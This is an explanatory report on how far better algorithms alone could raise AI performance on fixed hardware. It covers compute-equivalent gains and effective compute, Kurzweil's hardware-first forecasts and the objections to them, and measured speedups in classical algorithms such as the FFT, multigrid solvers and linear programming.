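# How much faster could better algorithms alone make AI? Estimates and limits of software gains on fixed hardware

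## What a software gain is and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve when developers acquire more and faster computer chips, and when they find better ways to use the chips they have. A software gain is the factor by which better algorithms, data or training techniques cut the computation that a given result requires. This report asks how much more people could get out of AI if they had only the chips that exist today. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, estimates ten to a hundred times more and expects the rest of the improvement to come from hardware, while other estimates are many powers of ten higher.

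The size of software gains affects how fast AI can change, because software improvements can be put to use sooner than new hardware. New chips need factories, electricity and years of construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a better training method can go straight into the next training run. A more efficient way of running models lowers costs at once.

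### Algorithms, training and FLOP

An algorithm, in the classical sense, is a finite set of instructions that a person or machine carries out step by step. *Means-fit effectivity* (2020), a paper on the foundations of computing, points out that this definition places no limit on resources. Even a procedure that would take longer than the age of the universe counts as an algorithm.

AI researchers care most about the resources an algorithm uses, and they use the word "algorithm" more loosely. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, apply it to a model's design, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, and even the way a developer divides a budget between a larger model and more data. "Software" is broader still. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, include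 synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate), techniques that developers apply after the main training, and every other improvement besides more compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls the usual phrase "algorithmic progress" a probable misnomer because that progress includes better data.

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network processes examples, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, the stage that uses the most computation, and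 post-training, which refines the result.

Training and inference both use computation, which is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Computers store real numbers in floating-point format, as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on such numbers. FLOP measures a quantity of computation and FLOP per second measures a rate, a distinction that *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares to that between a stock and a flow. A chip that sustains 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a day performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. "Compute" can mean the quantity, the rate or the chips themselves, which causes some confusion in this debate.

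Running a language model takes about 2ND FLOP and training it takes about 6ND, according to a standard approximation given in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026). Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces into which the model divides text. Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Generating an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, so the developer could serve about three billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training.

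### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Improvements in AI are hard to compare because they are measured in different units, such as points on a mathematics test or accuracy in predicting the next word. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts these improvements into training compute. Developers train a model by the old method with compute C, then apply the new technique at the same C and record the higher performance. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to reach that performance. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so if the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5. Both training runs must use compute as efficiently as their method allows, because an inefficient run of the old method would make the gain look larger than it is.

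Effective compute, which builds on the same idea, is physical compute multiplied by the software gain since some reference date. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of the reference date amounts to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this measure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* to show hardware growth and algorithmic improvement on a single graph. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves each year, then effective compute doubles every 12 months, as Erdil and Besiroglu put it in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). On fixed hardware, effective compute can grow only through software gains.

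A single number does not show how broadly a technique helps or how much compute it adds when the model is used. A gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful as five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help with almost everything, while a technique such as teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic. Some techniques also reduce the need for training but increase the compute used for inference. For example, a developer can get a better result without retraining by having a model write a hundred candidate answers and selecting the best, but this takes roughly a hundred times the inference compute.

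The gain can also depend on the scale at which it is measured. Suppose a new method needs 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP where the old one needed 10<sup>21</sup>, and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP where the old one needed 10<sup>26</sup>. The gain is then ten for a small developer and a hundred for a large one, although both have adopted the same method. For scale-dependent improvements like this, Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

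When the gain varies with scale, its size also depends on the direction of the comparison, a problem that *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises. In the invented case, 10 and about 18 are both correct measures of the same advance for a developer with 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP available. The new method could match the developer's old results with a tenth of that compute. But if the developer uses all of it on the new method, the old method would need about 18 times as much compute to match the new results, assuming the gain rises smoothly between the two scales.

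Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also fits the definition poorly. The small model can reach a given ability with far less training compute of its own, but Epoch AI notes that the usual interpretation of effective compute does not hold in this case. The reduction depends on someone having already trained the larger model, and distillation does not let a developer go beyond what that model can do.

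### Running speed, training cost and the pace of research

"Faster AI through better algorithms" may refer to any of three quantities: the speed at which a fixed model runs, the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, or the pace at which research improves either one.

The narrowest kind of software gain is a faster way to run a model without changing its parameters or the chip. Some of these gains don't appear in a count of FLOP. FlashAttention, for example, shortens the run by reducing the time a chip spends moving data to and from memory, but the number of operations stays the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that this kind of tuning always has a limit for a given chip and method, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit. A developer who already gets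 40% of the chip's peak rate can make the run at most 2.5 times faster by using the chip better.

Training efficiency allows much more freedom, because the new model only has to be as capable as the old one. It can have a different design, fewer parameters or better data. A limit on how fast a given model can run therefore does not apply to the compute needed to train an equally capable model.

Even when a better method reduces both training and running compute, it reduces them by different factors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out the reasoning. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If developers follow the common practice of increasing N and D in equal proportion, training compute grows as the square of N, while running compute per token grows only in proportion to N. If a better method then achieves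 the same ability with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, training takes a hundredth of the compute and running takes a tenth. Two commentators could therefore report the same improvement as a hundredfold or a tenfold gain, depending on whether they measure training or running compute.

People often mix software gains in training with gains in inference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three widely quoted yearly rates that seem to confirm each other independently, and finds that two cover training while the third covers the price of inference at a fixed quality.

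Running a model with less compute is also different from making it more capable. It allows more copies to run, or the same number to run faster. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to economic models that treat the two as interchangeable. If they were, he writes, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, which seems right.

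The pace of research is the rate at which running speed or training efficiency changes, usually expressed as a factor per year.

### A limit on the level and a limit on the pace

If efficiency improves by a constant factor g each year, the total gain after t years is g<sup>t</sup>, and a total gain of G takes log G / log g years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses g = 3 for training. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 2.1 years and a hundredfold gain about 4.2 years. After two years, a training run that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 of the same chips running for the same time.

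| Total gain | At 2 times a year | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 years | 12.6 years | 6 years |

If only one to two orders of magnitude of software gains remained, and training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, developers would exhaust those gains within about two to four years. Anyone who accepts both that low ceiling and that rate has to expect software progress to nearly stop soon. Otherwise, they have to give up the ceiling, doubt the rate, or say that the ceiling applies to something else, such as the speed of a fixed model.

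A ceiling on the pace of progress delays gains but doesn't limit their eventual size. If some shortage held progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, a hundredfold gain would take a little over 11 years and a millionfold gain about 34. A ceiling on the level, by contrast, stops progress when developers reach it, however quickly they got there.

A flattening trend does not show how much room for improvement remains. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who express the distance to the limit as a factor of effective compute, warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

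The number of years a software gain represents also depends on whether a "year of progress" includes hardware growth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* counts a tenfold gain as one year, because effective compute for AI training, which includes hardware growth, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At a software-only rate of threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years.

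### What "hardware is the binding constraint" can mean

A resource is a binding constraint when a shortage of it limits the outcome, so that more of anything else makes little difference. Hardware could be a binding constraint on running AI systems, training them, or researching better methods.

A developer may have too little compute to run enough copies of a capable system to be useful. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters for each token and produces 100 tokens a second. By the 2ND rule it needs 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so a chip that sustains 10<sup>15</sup> could in principle run five copies. If researchers halve the compute per token, the same chip could run ten. Software gains like this ease the shortage by increasing the number of copies, while their quality stays the same.

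The shortage may instead lie in training. If some ability takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with present methods and the largest run anyone can manage is 10<sup>26</sup>, the gap is a factor of a hundred. A hundred times more compute would close it, and so would a hundredfold gain in training efficiency at that scale. Whether software alone can close the gap depends on the software ceiling. If better algorithms could raise efficiency at most tenfold, the developer would still need ten times the hardware.

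The remaining possibility is that researchers have too little compute for experiments. They test an idea by training models with and without it. A fixed stock of chips can test many ideas if the benefits show up in small models, but far fewer if the benefits appear only in large ones, because each test then uses a large share of the chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* concludes that rapid progress through software alone is less likely if it takes a lot of compute to show that the most important advances work. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones in small trials but would do better at larger scale.

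An argument about one of these shortages may not apply to another. For instance, Tadepalli's model of AI research counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, and he states that it does not describe how a shortage of training or experimental compute could stop an acceleration. In practice, the three uses also compete for the same chips, so a developer who uses more of them for experiments has fewer for training and for users.

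A shortage of experimental compute mainly delays the discovery of better methods. It does not lower the total gain those methods could bring on the same chips, except when a method's advantage appears only in runs too large for those chips to complete. With hardware fixed, researchers could neither confirm such a method's advantage nor use it.

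## Kurzweil's estimates and the case for hardware first

Ray Kurzweil bases his AI forecasts mainly on the falling price of computation, and better algorithms play only a small part in them. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted human-level AI at the end of the 2020s. He predicted the Singularity, his name for a vast expansion of human intelligence as people merge with machines, for 2045.

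### Why Kurzweil counts on hardware

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that computing power grows exponentially because each generation of computers helps engineers design the next. In his model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. He adds that spending on computers also rises exponentially, so the growth rate increases over time.

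He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and gave a formula that matches the record:

log<sub>10</sub>(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

It gives about 4.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second for 2001 and about 10<sup>16</sup> for 2023. Kurzweil's unit, "calculations per second", is looser than FLOP per second. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019, but thought three-dimensional circuits or some other technology would take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes.

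Kurzweil estimates that physics would allow a kilogram of well-organised matter to perform about 10<sup>42</sup> calculations per second without producing significant heat. That is 10<sup>26</sup> times what he thinks a human brain needs.

The model has no variable for software, since W covers only the knowledge of how to build computers. But Kurzweil writes in the same essay that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. It also requires what he calls the software of intelligence, which he expected researchers to obtain by scanning the brain and copying its methods. Because brain scanners were also improving exponentially, he thought the software would follow soon after the hardware.

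In 2005, Kurzweil forecast that hardware able to do the brain's work would cost about $1,000 by around 2020, and that the software would take about a decade longer. By his account, people would have enough computing power during the 2020s but not yet the software.

### Programmers' output and the efficiency of programs

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, objected that hardware was improving exponentially while software was not. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply on the website Edge, Kurzweil estimated that software development productivity doubles about every six years and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every year.

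At those rates, software productivity grows tenfold in 20 years while hardware improves a millionfold. In 40 years, software productivity grows a hundredfold and hardware improves a trillionfold. Anyone who takes the six-year figure as the speed of software progress will conclude that nearly all the improvement comes from hardware.

However, the figure measures output per programmer, which is not a software gain in the sense used for AI. Kurzweil's evidence is that teams of three or four people in his companies did in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If "a few months" means three, the work took 9 to 12 person-months instead of 144 or more, a gain of at least 12 to 16 times. A six-year doubling time gives a gain of 18 times over 25 years, so the estimate fits the anecdote.

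Programmer productivity and program efficiency can improve separately. A programmer who uses a ready-made sorting routine finishes in an hour instead of a day, but the program may run no faster. A mathematician who spends five years finding a method that needs a hundredth of the operations has produced very little code, but everyone who adopts the method gets a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

Convenience for programmers can even reduce efficiency. Lanier complained that computers responded more slowly to a key press than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil answered that such delays generally come from new features, and that response times would fall quickly if users stopped asking for more. That is a fair defence of the software, but it implies that developers had used much of the hardware improvement for things other than speed.

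Kurzweil also compares the price and performance of speech recognition software. In 1985, a package cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training on the user's voice. By 2000, a $50 package had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. The comparison does not hold the computer fixed, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than faster chips or a larger market.

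### How much computation a brain needs

To predict from hardware trends when AI will arrive, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computing power it requires. He starts with the amount of computation researchers had used to reproduce the function of certain brain regions, then scales it up to the whole brain.

He takes the estimate for the retina from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The retina's image-processing layer detects edges and motion in about a million small regions and performs ten million detections a second. Moravec judged from decades of work on robot vision that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to match each detection, or 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second for 0.02 grams of nerve tissue. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so matching all of it would take roughly 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

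The estimate from hearing uses the work of Lloyd Watts, who built software that reproduces parts of the human auditory system. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by a thousand again gives about 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain.

Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated a patch of the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement. Their simulation learned to associate a tone with a puff of air on the eyelid, much as people and animals do. It contained about 10<sup>4</sup> neurons and needed about 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second, or 10<sup>4</sup> per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would need about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second.

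Kurzweil takes the agreement among these results as support for the method, but the support is limited because all three assume that the rest of the brain works like the small part researchers understood best. The cerebellum figure may also be too low, because the simulation had about 30 connections per neuron (300,000 in total), while Kurzweil assumes a thousand per neuron for the brain. To be cautious, he uses 10<sup>16</sup>.

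Kurzweil thinks that copying a particular person's mind might require simulating every neuron in detail. He multiplies 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by a thousand connections each and assumes that each connection can act once every five milliseconds, which gives about 10<sup>16</sup> events per second. He estimates that modeling each event takes about a thousand calculations, for a total of about 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second. His 2001 essay used the same numbers of neurons and connections but only one calculation per event, which gave 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for the whole brain.

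The figure he adopts is therefore one to two orders of magnitude higher than the results from brain regions and three orders lower than the figure for a detailed simulation. The lowest and highest figures differ by five orders of magnitude.

These larger gaps amount to a software gain, although Kurzweil does not call them one. A program that does the same job as a brain region without imitating each neuron needs less computation, by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000 on his figures. In 2001 he had already mentioned that such efficient simulations need about a thousand times less computation than the neurons they replace could theoretically perform.

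When two methods give the same result, Kurzweil counts only the computation used by the more efficient one, a rule he calls the equivalence principle. His estimate for the brain therefore depends on how good the known algorithms are. Moravec's figure of a hundred instructions per detection reflects the vision programs of his time. If someone found a way to do it in ten, the whole-brain estimate based on the retina would fall from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup>. The calculation shows how much computing power would be enough with methods like those of 2005, but better methods could need less.

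### What a software gain is worth in years

In a passage headed "Accelerating Algorithms", Kurzweil describes dramatic improvements in software efficiency on constant hardware, including a 300,000-fold fall in the operations needed for one kind of equation. He thinks most computation-heavy algorithms have improved significantly. But he calls these gains less predictable than hardware gains, since a single discovery can match years of progress in chips. He therefore leaves them out, writing that "we do not rely on ongoing progress in software efficiency".

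By Kurzweil's own arithmetic, the omission makes little difference to his dates. He writes that if he had underestimated the computation a brain needs by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so he is assuming that hardware doubles roughly every ten months. At that rate, a tenfold software gain brings the date forward by a little under three years, and a hundredfold gain by a little over five.

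| Basis of the estimate | Calculations per second | Change in date compared with 10<sup>16</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled up by weight | 10<sup>14</sup> | about 5 years earlier |
| Locating sounds, scaled up by number of neurons | 10<sup>14</sup> | about 5 years earlier |
| Cerebellum, scaled up by number of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | about 3 years earlier |
| Figure Kurzweil adopts | 10<sup>16</sup> | none |
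| Every neuron in detail | 10<sup>19</sup> | about 8 years later |

Larger errors would cause even less delay in proportion to their size, because Kurzweil expects hardware growth to speed up. He estimates that a millionfold error would add about 15 years and a billionfold error about 21. By this reasoning, almost no software gain could be important, since hardware would soon deliver the same improvement.

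All of this assumes that hardware keeps improving, so that a hundredfold software gain only brings forward by five years what better chips would have made possible anyway. If chips stopped improving, software would be the only source of improvement. Kurzweil didn't need to consider how far software could go alone, so we can learn very little about that from his forecast.

### Where "ten to a hundred times" comes from

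The estimate that software can contribute one to two orders of magnitude, with hardware supplying the rest, is hard to trace to anything Kurzweil wrote. He sets no such limit in his estimates of brain capacity or his passage on algorithms in 2005, or in his remarks on software productivity in the reply to Lanier. Such a limit would also fit poorly with his own examples, one of which is a 300,000-fold gain.

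Factors of about this size do appear in Kurzweil's work, but they describe other things. He added a margin of ten to a hundred times to his brain estimates. His figure for programmers' productivity implies a tenfold gain in 20 years and a hundredfold gain in 40, the span from 2005 to 2045. In the 2001 essay, he writes that the calculations in a neural network cost at least a hundred times less than conventional ones, and that this is worth about six years. That saving comes largely from special circuits, so most of it is a hardware gain.

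Someone could have turned any of these into a statement about software in general, and Kurzweil may have done so himself in conversation. Without a text that gives his reasons, the figure is best treated as an example of a kind of estimate, in which software adds a useful but modest multiplier to a hardware trend, rather than as a calculated ceiling.

### Moravec's argument that AI waited for hardware

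Moravec gave a more direct reason for putting hardware first. His 1997 essay "When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?", which Kurzweil quotes at length, argues that AI had disappointed people for so long because researchers had too little computing power. After half a century, computers had barely reached the mental level of an insect, and many researchers had concluded that human-level AI was centuries away. But around 1990, the power available to a single AI program had started to double every year. It rose from 30 million instructions per second in 1994 to 500 million in 1998, and ideas that people had written off were beginning to work.

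If that pace had continued, a single program would have reached Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second around 2016. That date fits the history of neural networks fairly well. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 to see the Perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer. It could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told Kurzweil that stacking many layers would solve the problem, but Rosenblatt died in 1971 before he could test this. Researchers began to use several layers about a decade later, but networks with many layers still needed more computing power and training data than was practical.

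Kurzweil writes that most researchers ignored neural networks until the mid-2010s, when better hardware "finally unlocked their latent potential". Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power a dollar could buy increased about 2.8 billion times. He compares the early networks to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which nobody could build until engineers had lighter and stronger materials.

This is good evidence that a shortage of hardware can hold back a sound idea for decades, but weaker evidence that hardware was the only thing missing. Researchers in 1971 wanted networks with many layers but lacked most of the methods that later made such networks train well, and they could hardly develop those methods without computers able to run the experiments. Moravec's argument is strongest as a claim that hardware determines how quickly people discover good software.

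One of Moravec's own examples suggests the opposite. In 1996 a program called EQP solved a problem in algebra by proving a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 million instructions per second, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> instructions in total. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain does that much in a second or two. We can't generalize from this narrow problem to intelligence as a whole, but it does show that an estimate of the brain's computing power may be a poor guide to what a task requires when a suitable algorithm is available.

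The history of supercomputers raises a similar difficulty. When Kurzweil published his book, IBM was completing Blue Gene/L, with a projected 3.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. That exceeded two of his three estimates for the whole brain. If getting enough computing power to run a mind had been the only obstacle, human-level AI should have been possible in about 2005 for anyone who could afford the machine.

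A defender of the hardware view can answer that the brain estimates leave out learning. Even if a computer learned as efficiently as a person, one that matched a brain's speed would need twenty years to learn what a twenty-year-old knows. A laboratory that wanted the result in a month would need 240 of these machines, and would need them again for every new idea it tested. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because the scarce resource is then compute for training and experiments, which Kurzweil's calculation does not estimate.

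### Lanier's and Allen's objections

Lanier complained that software was "brittle" as well as slow. He thought it was close to impossible to make a computer do complicated things reliably while keeping the program easy to modify. He thought Kurzweil was relying on a deus ex machina by assuming that the software would somehow appear once the hardware existed.

Kurzweil replied that complex software already landed aircraft and monitored patients with very few failures. He also argued, more convincingly, that nobody would have to write an intelligent program line by line. He estimated that the useful information in the human genome compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes, yet this is enough to produce a brain with a hundred trillion connections. The genome specifies a process that starts largely random and then organises itself through experience. Kurzweil expected AI to gain its complexity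 in the same way, from methods such as neural networks that learn from examples. He was right about this, since the parameters of today's language models come from training and no programmer could have written them by hand.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed Kurzweil's timetable in an October 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article written with Mark Greaves. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software, which people could get by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these to succeed by 2045. He argued that brain science advances irregularly, that each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one beneath it, and that a brain scan is of little use unless we know how the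 brain's parts behave. He also thought AI research was far from its goal and not improving exponentially.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. The two men agreed that hardware alone would not be enough, but they disagreed about how fast people would learn to write the software, and neither had a good way to measure that speed. AI Impacts criticizes Allen on the grounds that a purely qualitative statement that progress is slow and the goal distant does not show that people will miss a particular date.

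Kurzweil's calculation has the same weakness. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrives at 2045. He expects $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second. He estimates the combined capacity of all human brains at 10<sup>26</sup>, so the new machines would have a billion times that capacity.

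AI Impacts finds it unclear why the great change should come when hardware reaches a billion times human capacity and not at parity, which Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s. It also notes that he argues software will develop quickly but doesn't compare its speed with that of hardware. This second problem is more serious here. Kurzweil says software will arrive about a decade after the hardware, but his evidence is growth in scanning resolution and brain data, and nobody knows how much of either is needed to produce a working algorithm.

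### How the forecasts have fared

In December 2026, Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is three years away and looks much less bold than it did when Allen wrote. Allen's doubts about building AI from scratch have held up poorly. In 2024 Kurzweil could already cite language models that wrote essays, passed bar exams and turned ordinary instructions into computer code, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

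Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. In 2001 he thought it conservative to predict detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and in 2005 he shortened this to twenty, which would have been 2025. Neuroscientists have not produced them. AI developers got their results by training large, fairly uniform networks on enormous amounts of data, without first working out how the brain works. Kurzweil had said in his reply to Lanier that copying the brain was not the only route. But he used the exponential growth in brain scanning to date the software's arrival, and that growth turned out to have little to do with it.

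Hardware has also improved more slowly than Kurzweil projected. He reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power at the time of writing as in 2005. His 2001 formula gives a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, so the actual improvement fell short by a factor of about 20. Computing power per dollar has doubled about every 16 months, while he had assumed a year or less. By his rule that a thousandfold gain takes eight years, a 20-fold shortfall should delay everything he projected by three or four years.

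He has nevertheless kept both dates, and he describes AI as achieving breakthroughs "sooner than even experts expected". In the introduction to the 2024 book he credits these breakthroughs to "algorithmic innovations and the emergence of big data", but in the chapter on neural networks he credits hardware. Both explanations can be true. If AI stayed on schedule while the price of computing fell more slowly than planned, developers may have spent far more on computers than he assumed, found better algorithms, or needed less computation than his brain estimates implied. Kurzweil's figures are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because he tracks what a dollar of hardware buys and never measures how much computation a fixed task requires.

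## Measured gains in classical algorithms

Outside machine learning, researchers can often measure a software gain directly, because the task stays the same. They count the operations that an old and a new method need for the same problem, or run both programs on the same computer and compare the times. Kurzweil popularized three such gains, of about 200, 43,000 and 300,000 times. All three are real, but they come from problems on which progress was unusually fast.

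### The three examples Kurzweil cites

The smallest gain is the easiest to check. The discrete Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a short sound recording, into its component frequencies. Computing it directly from the definition requires multiplying each of n samples by a separate factor for each of n frequencies, which takes n² multiplications, or 1,048,576 for 1,024 samples.

In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT). It splits n samples into the even-numbered and odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results with n/2 multiplications. Each half is transformed the same way, until only single samples remain. For 1,024 samples this takes ten rounds of 512 multiplications, or 5,120 in all, about 205 times fewer than calculating the transform directly. This count is the same on any computer, but the gain in running time can differ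 because a program also adds numbers and moves data through memory.

The 300,000-fold gain concerns elliptic partial differential equations, which describe steady states such as the temperature inside a block of metal whose surface stays at a fixed temperature. To find that temperature, a program divides the block into a grid and calculates a value at every grid point. Jon Bentley, a computer scientist, compared the operation counts of successive methods in his column "Programming Pearls". For a grid with N points along each side, Gaussian elimination, the method used in 1945, needs about N<sup>7</sup> operations. The multigrid method of the 1970s, which works out the broad pattern on coarse grids and the detail on fine ones, needs about 60N<sup>3</sup>. When N = 64, Gaussian elimination takes 4.4 trillion operations and multigrid takes 16 million, a gain of about 280,000-fold.

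The gains differ greatly for other equations of the same kind. In the mid-1970s, numerical analysts estimated that, for solutions accurate to about 1%, the gains since 1945 were 800 times for the simplest equation in two dimensions, 50,000 times for the same equation in three, and 12 billion times for a general three-dimensional equation with curved boundaries.

The third example comes from linear programming, a way of finding the best use of limited resources, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The German mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that took about a minute to solve in 2003 would have taken 82 years with the computers and software of 1988. The 82-year figure is an extrapolation, not a measured running time. Grötschel attributed a factor of 1,000 of this 43-million-fold improvement to processors and a factor of 43,000 to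 algorithms.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, calculates that Grötschel's figures amount to speed doubling about once a year, and thinks Grötschel very likely chose the problem because its speedup was large. Critics of Kurzweil accepted that linear programming had improved greatly, but similarly objected that he had quoted the application with the greatest speedup of the many his source discussed. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology said that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, point out that the council's only example was linear solvers.

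Other gains measured in the same field are smaller but still large. Robert Bixby, a developer of commercial solvers, reported that algorithms for another class of linear programs became 3,300 times faster in the years before 2004, while hardware improved 1,600-fold. He found little further gain from algorithms between 2004 and 2011. Bixby also tested versions of the solver CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 practical problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The solver's speed roughly doubled each year, and he appears to have used the same computer throughout. Results from so many problems are much harder to dismiss than Grötschel's single case, although Grace notes that people started paying attention to this field because it had improved so fast.

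### Why gains grow with the size of the problem

The same algorithmic improvement can produce a larger gain on a larger problem. Suppose an old method needs n² operations and a new one needs n log₂ n. For a thousand items, the old method takes a million operations and the new one about 10,000, so the gain is about 100-fold. For a million items, the counts are a trillion and about 20 million, so the gain is about 50,000-fold.

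Bentley's example is even more sensitive to size. The ratio of N<sup>7</sup> to 60N<sup>3</sup> grows as the fourth power of N, so doubling the grid from 64 to 128 points a side raises the gain from 280,000 to about 4.5 million. A software gain quoted for a classical algorithm is therefore incomplete without the size of the problem.

Sherry and Thompson took this into account in the broadest survey of the subject. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for the same problem. Within each family, they recorded every discovery that made the worst-case number of operations grow more slowly with input size. They converted these gains into average yearly improvements at three input sizes and compared them with chip performance from 1978 to 2017.

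| Items in the problem | Gain from n² to n log n | Median family's yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 100 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 33 million | 28% | 43% |

Over 40 years, a gain of 6% a year compounds to about tenfold, 15% to about 270-fold and 28% to about 19,000-fold. The "ten to a hundred times" associated with Kurzweil therefore fairly describes what the median algorithm family gained over several decades on problems of modest size.

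Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These largest gains generally came from replacing a method whose running time grew exponentially with one whose running time grew as a fixed power of n, and no realistic amount of hardware could have matched them. Within a family, long periods of little progress separated large jumps.

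Sherry and Thompson's method ignores constant multipliers, so it would exaggerate progress if newer algorithms tended to have larger ones. To check, they reconstructed the number of steps in the first and last algorithms of 65% of the families, and found almost no such tendency. Matrix multiplication is an exception. To their knowledge, nobody has implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors, because the constants are too large.

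The survey has two omissions that matter more for AI. It covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, while neural networks give approximate ones. It also doesn't count speedups on practical problems, even thousandfold ones, unless the worst case improves.

### Programs tested on equal hardware

Grace looked mainly at practical performance in six domains: logical satisfiability, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that algorithms had contributed between half as much as hardware and about as much. On a logarithmic scale, that would mean software gains of a thousandfold to a millionfold over a period when hardware improved a millionfold.

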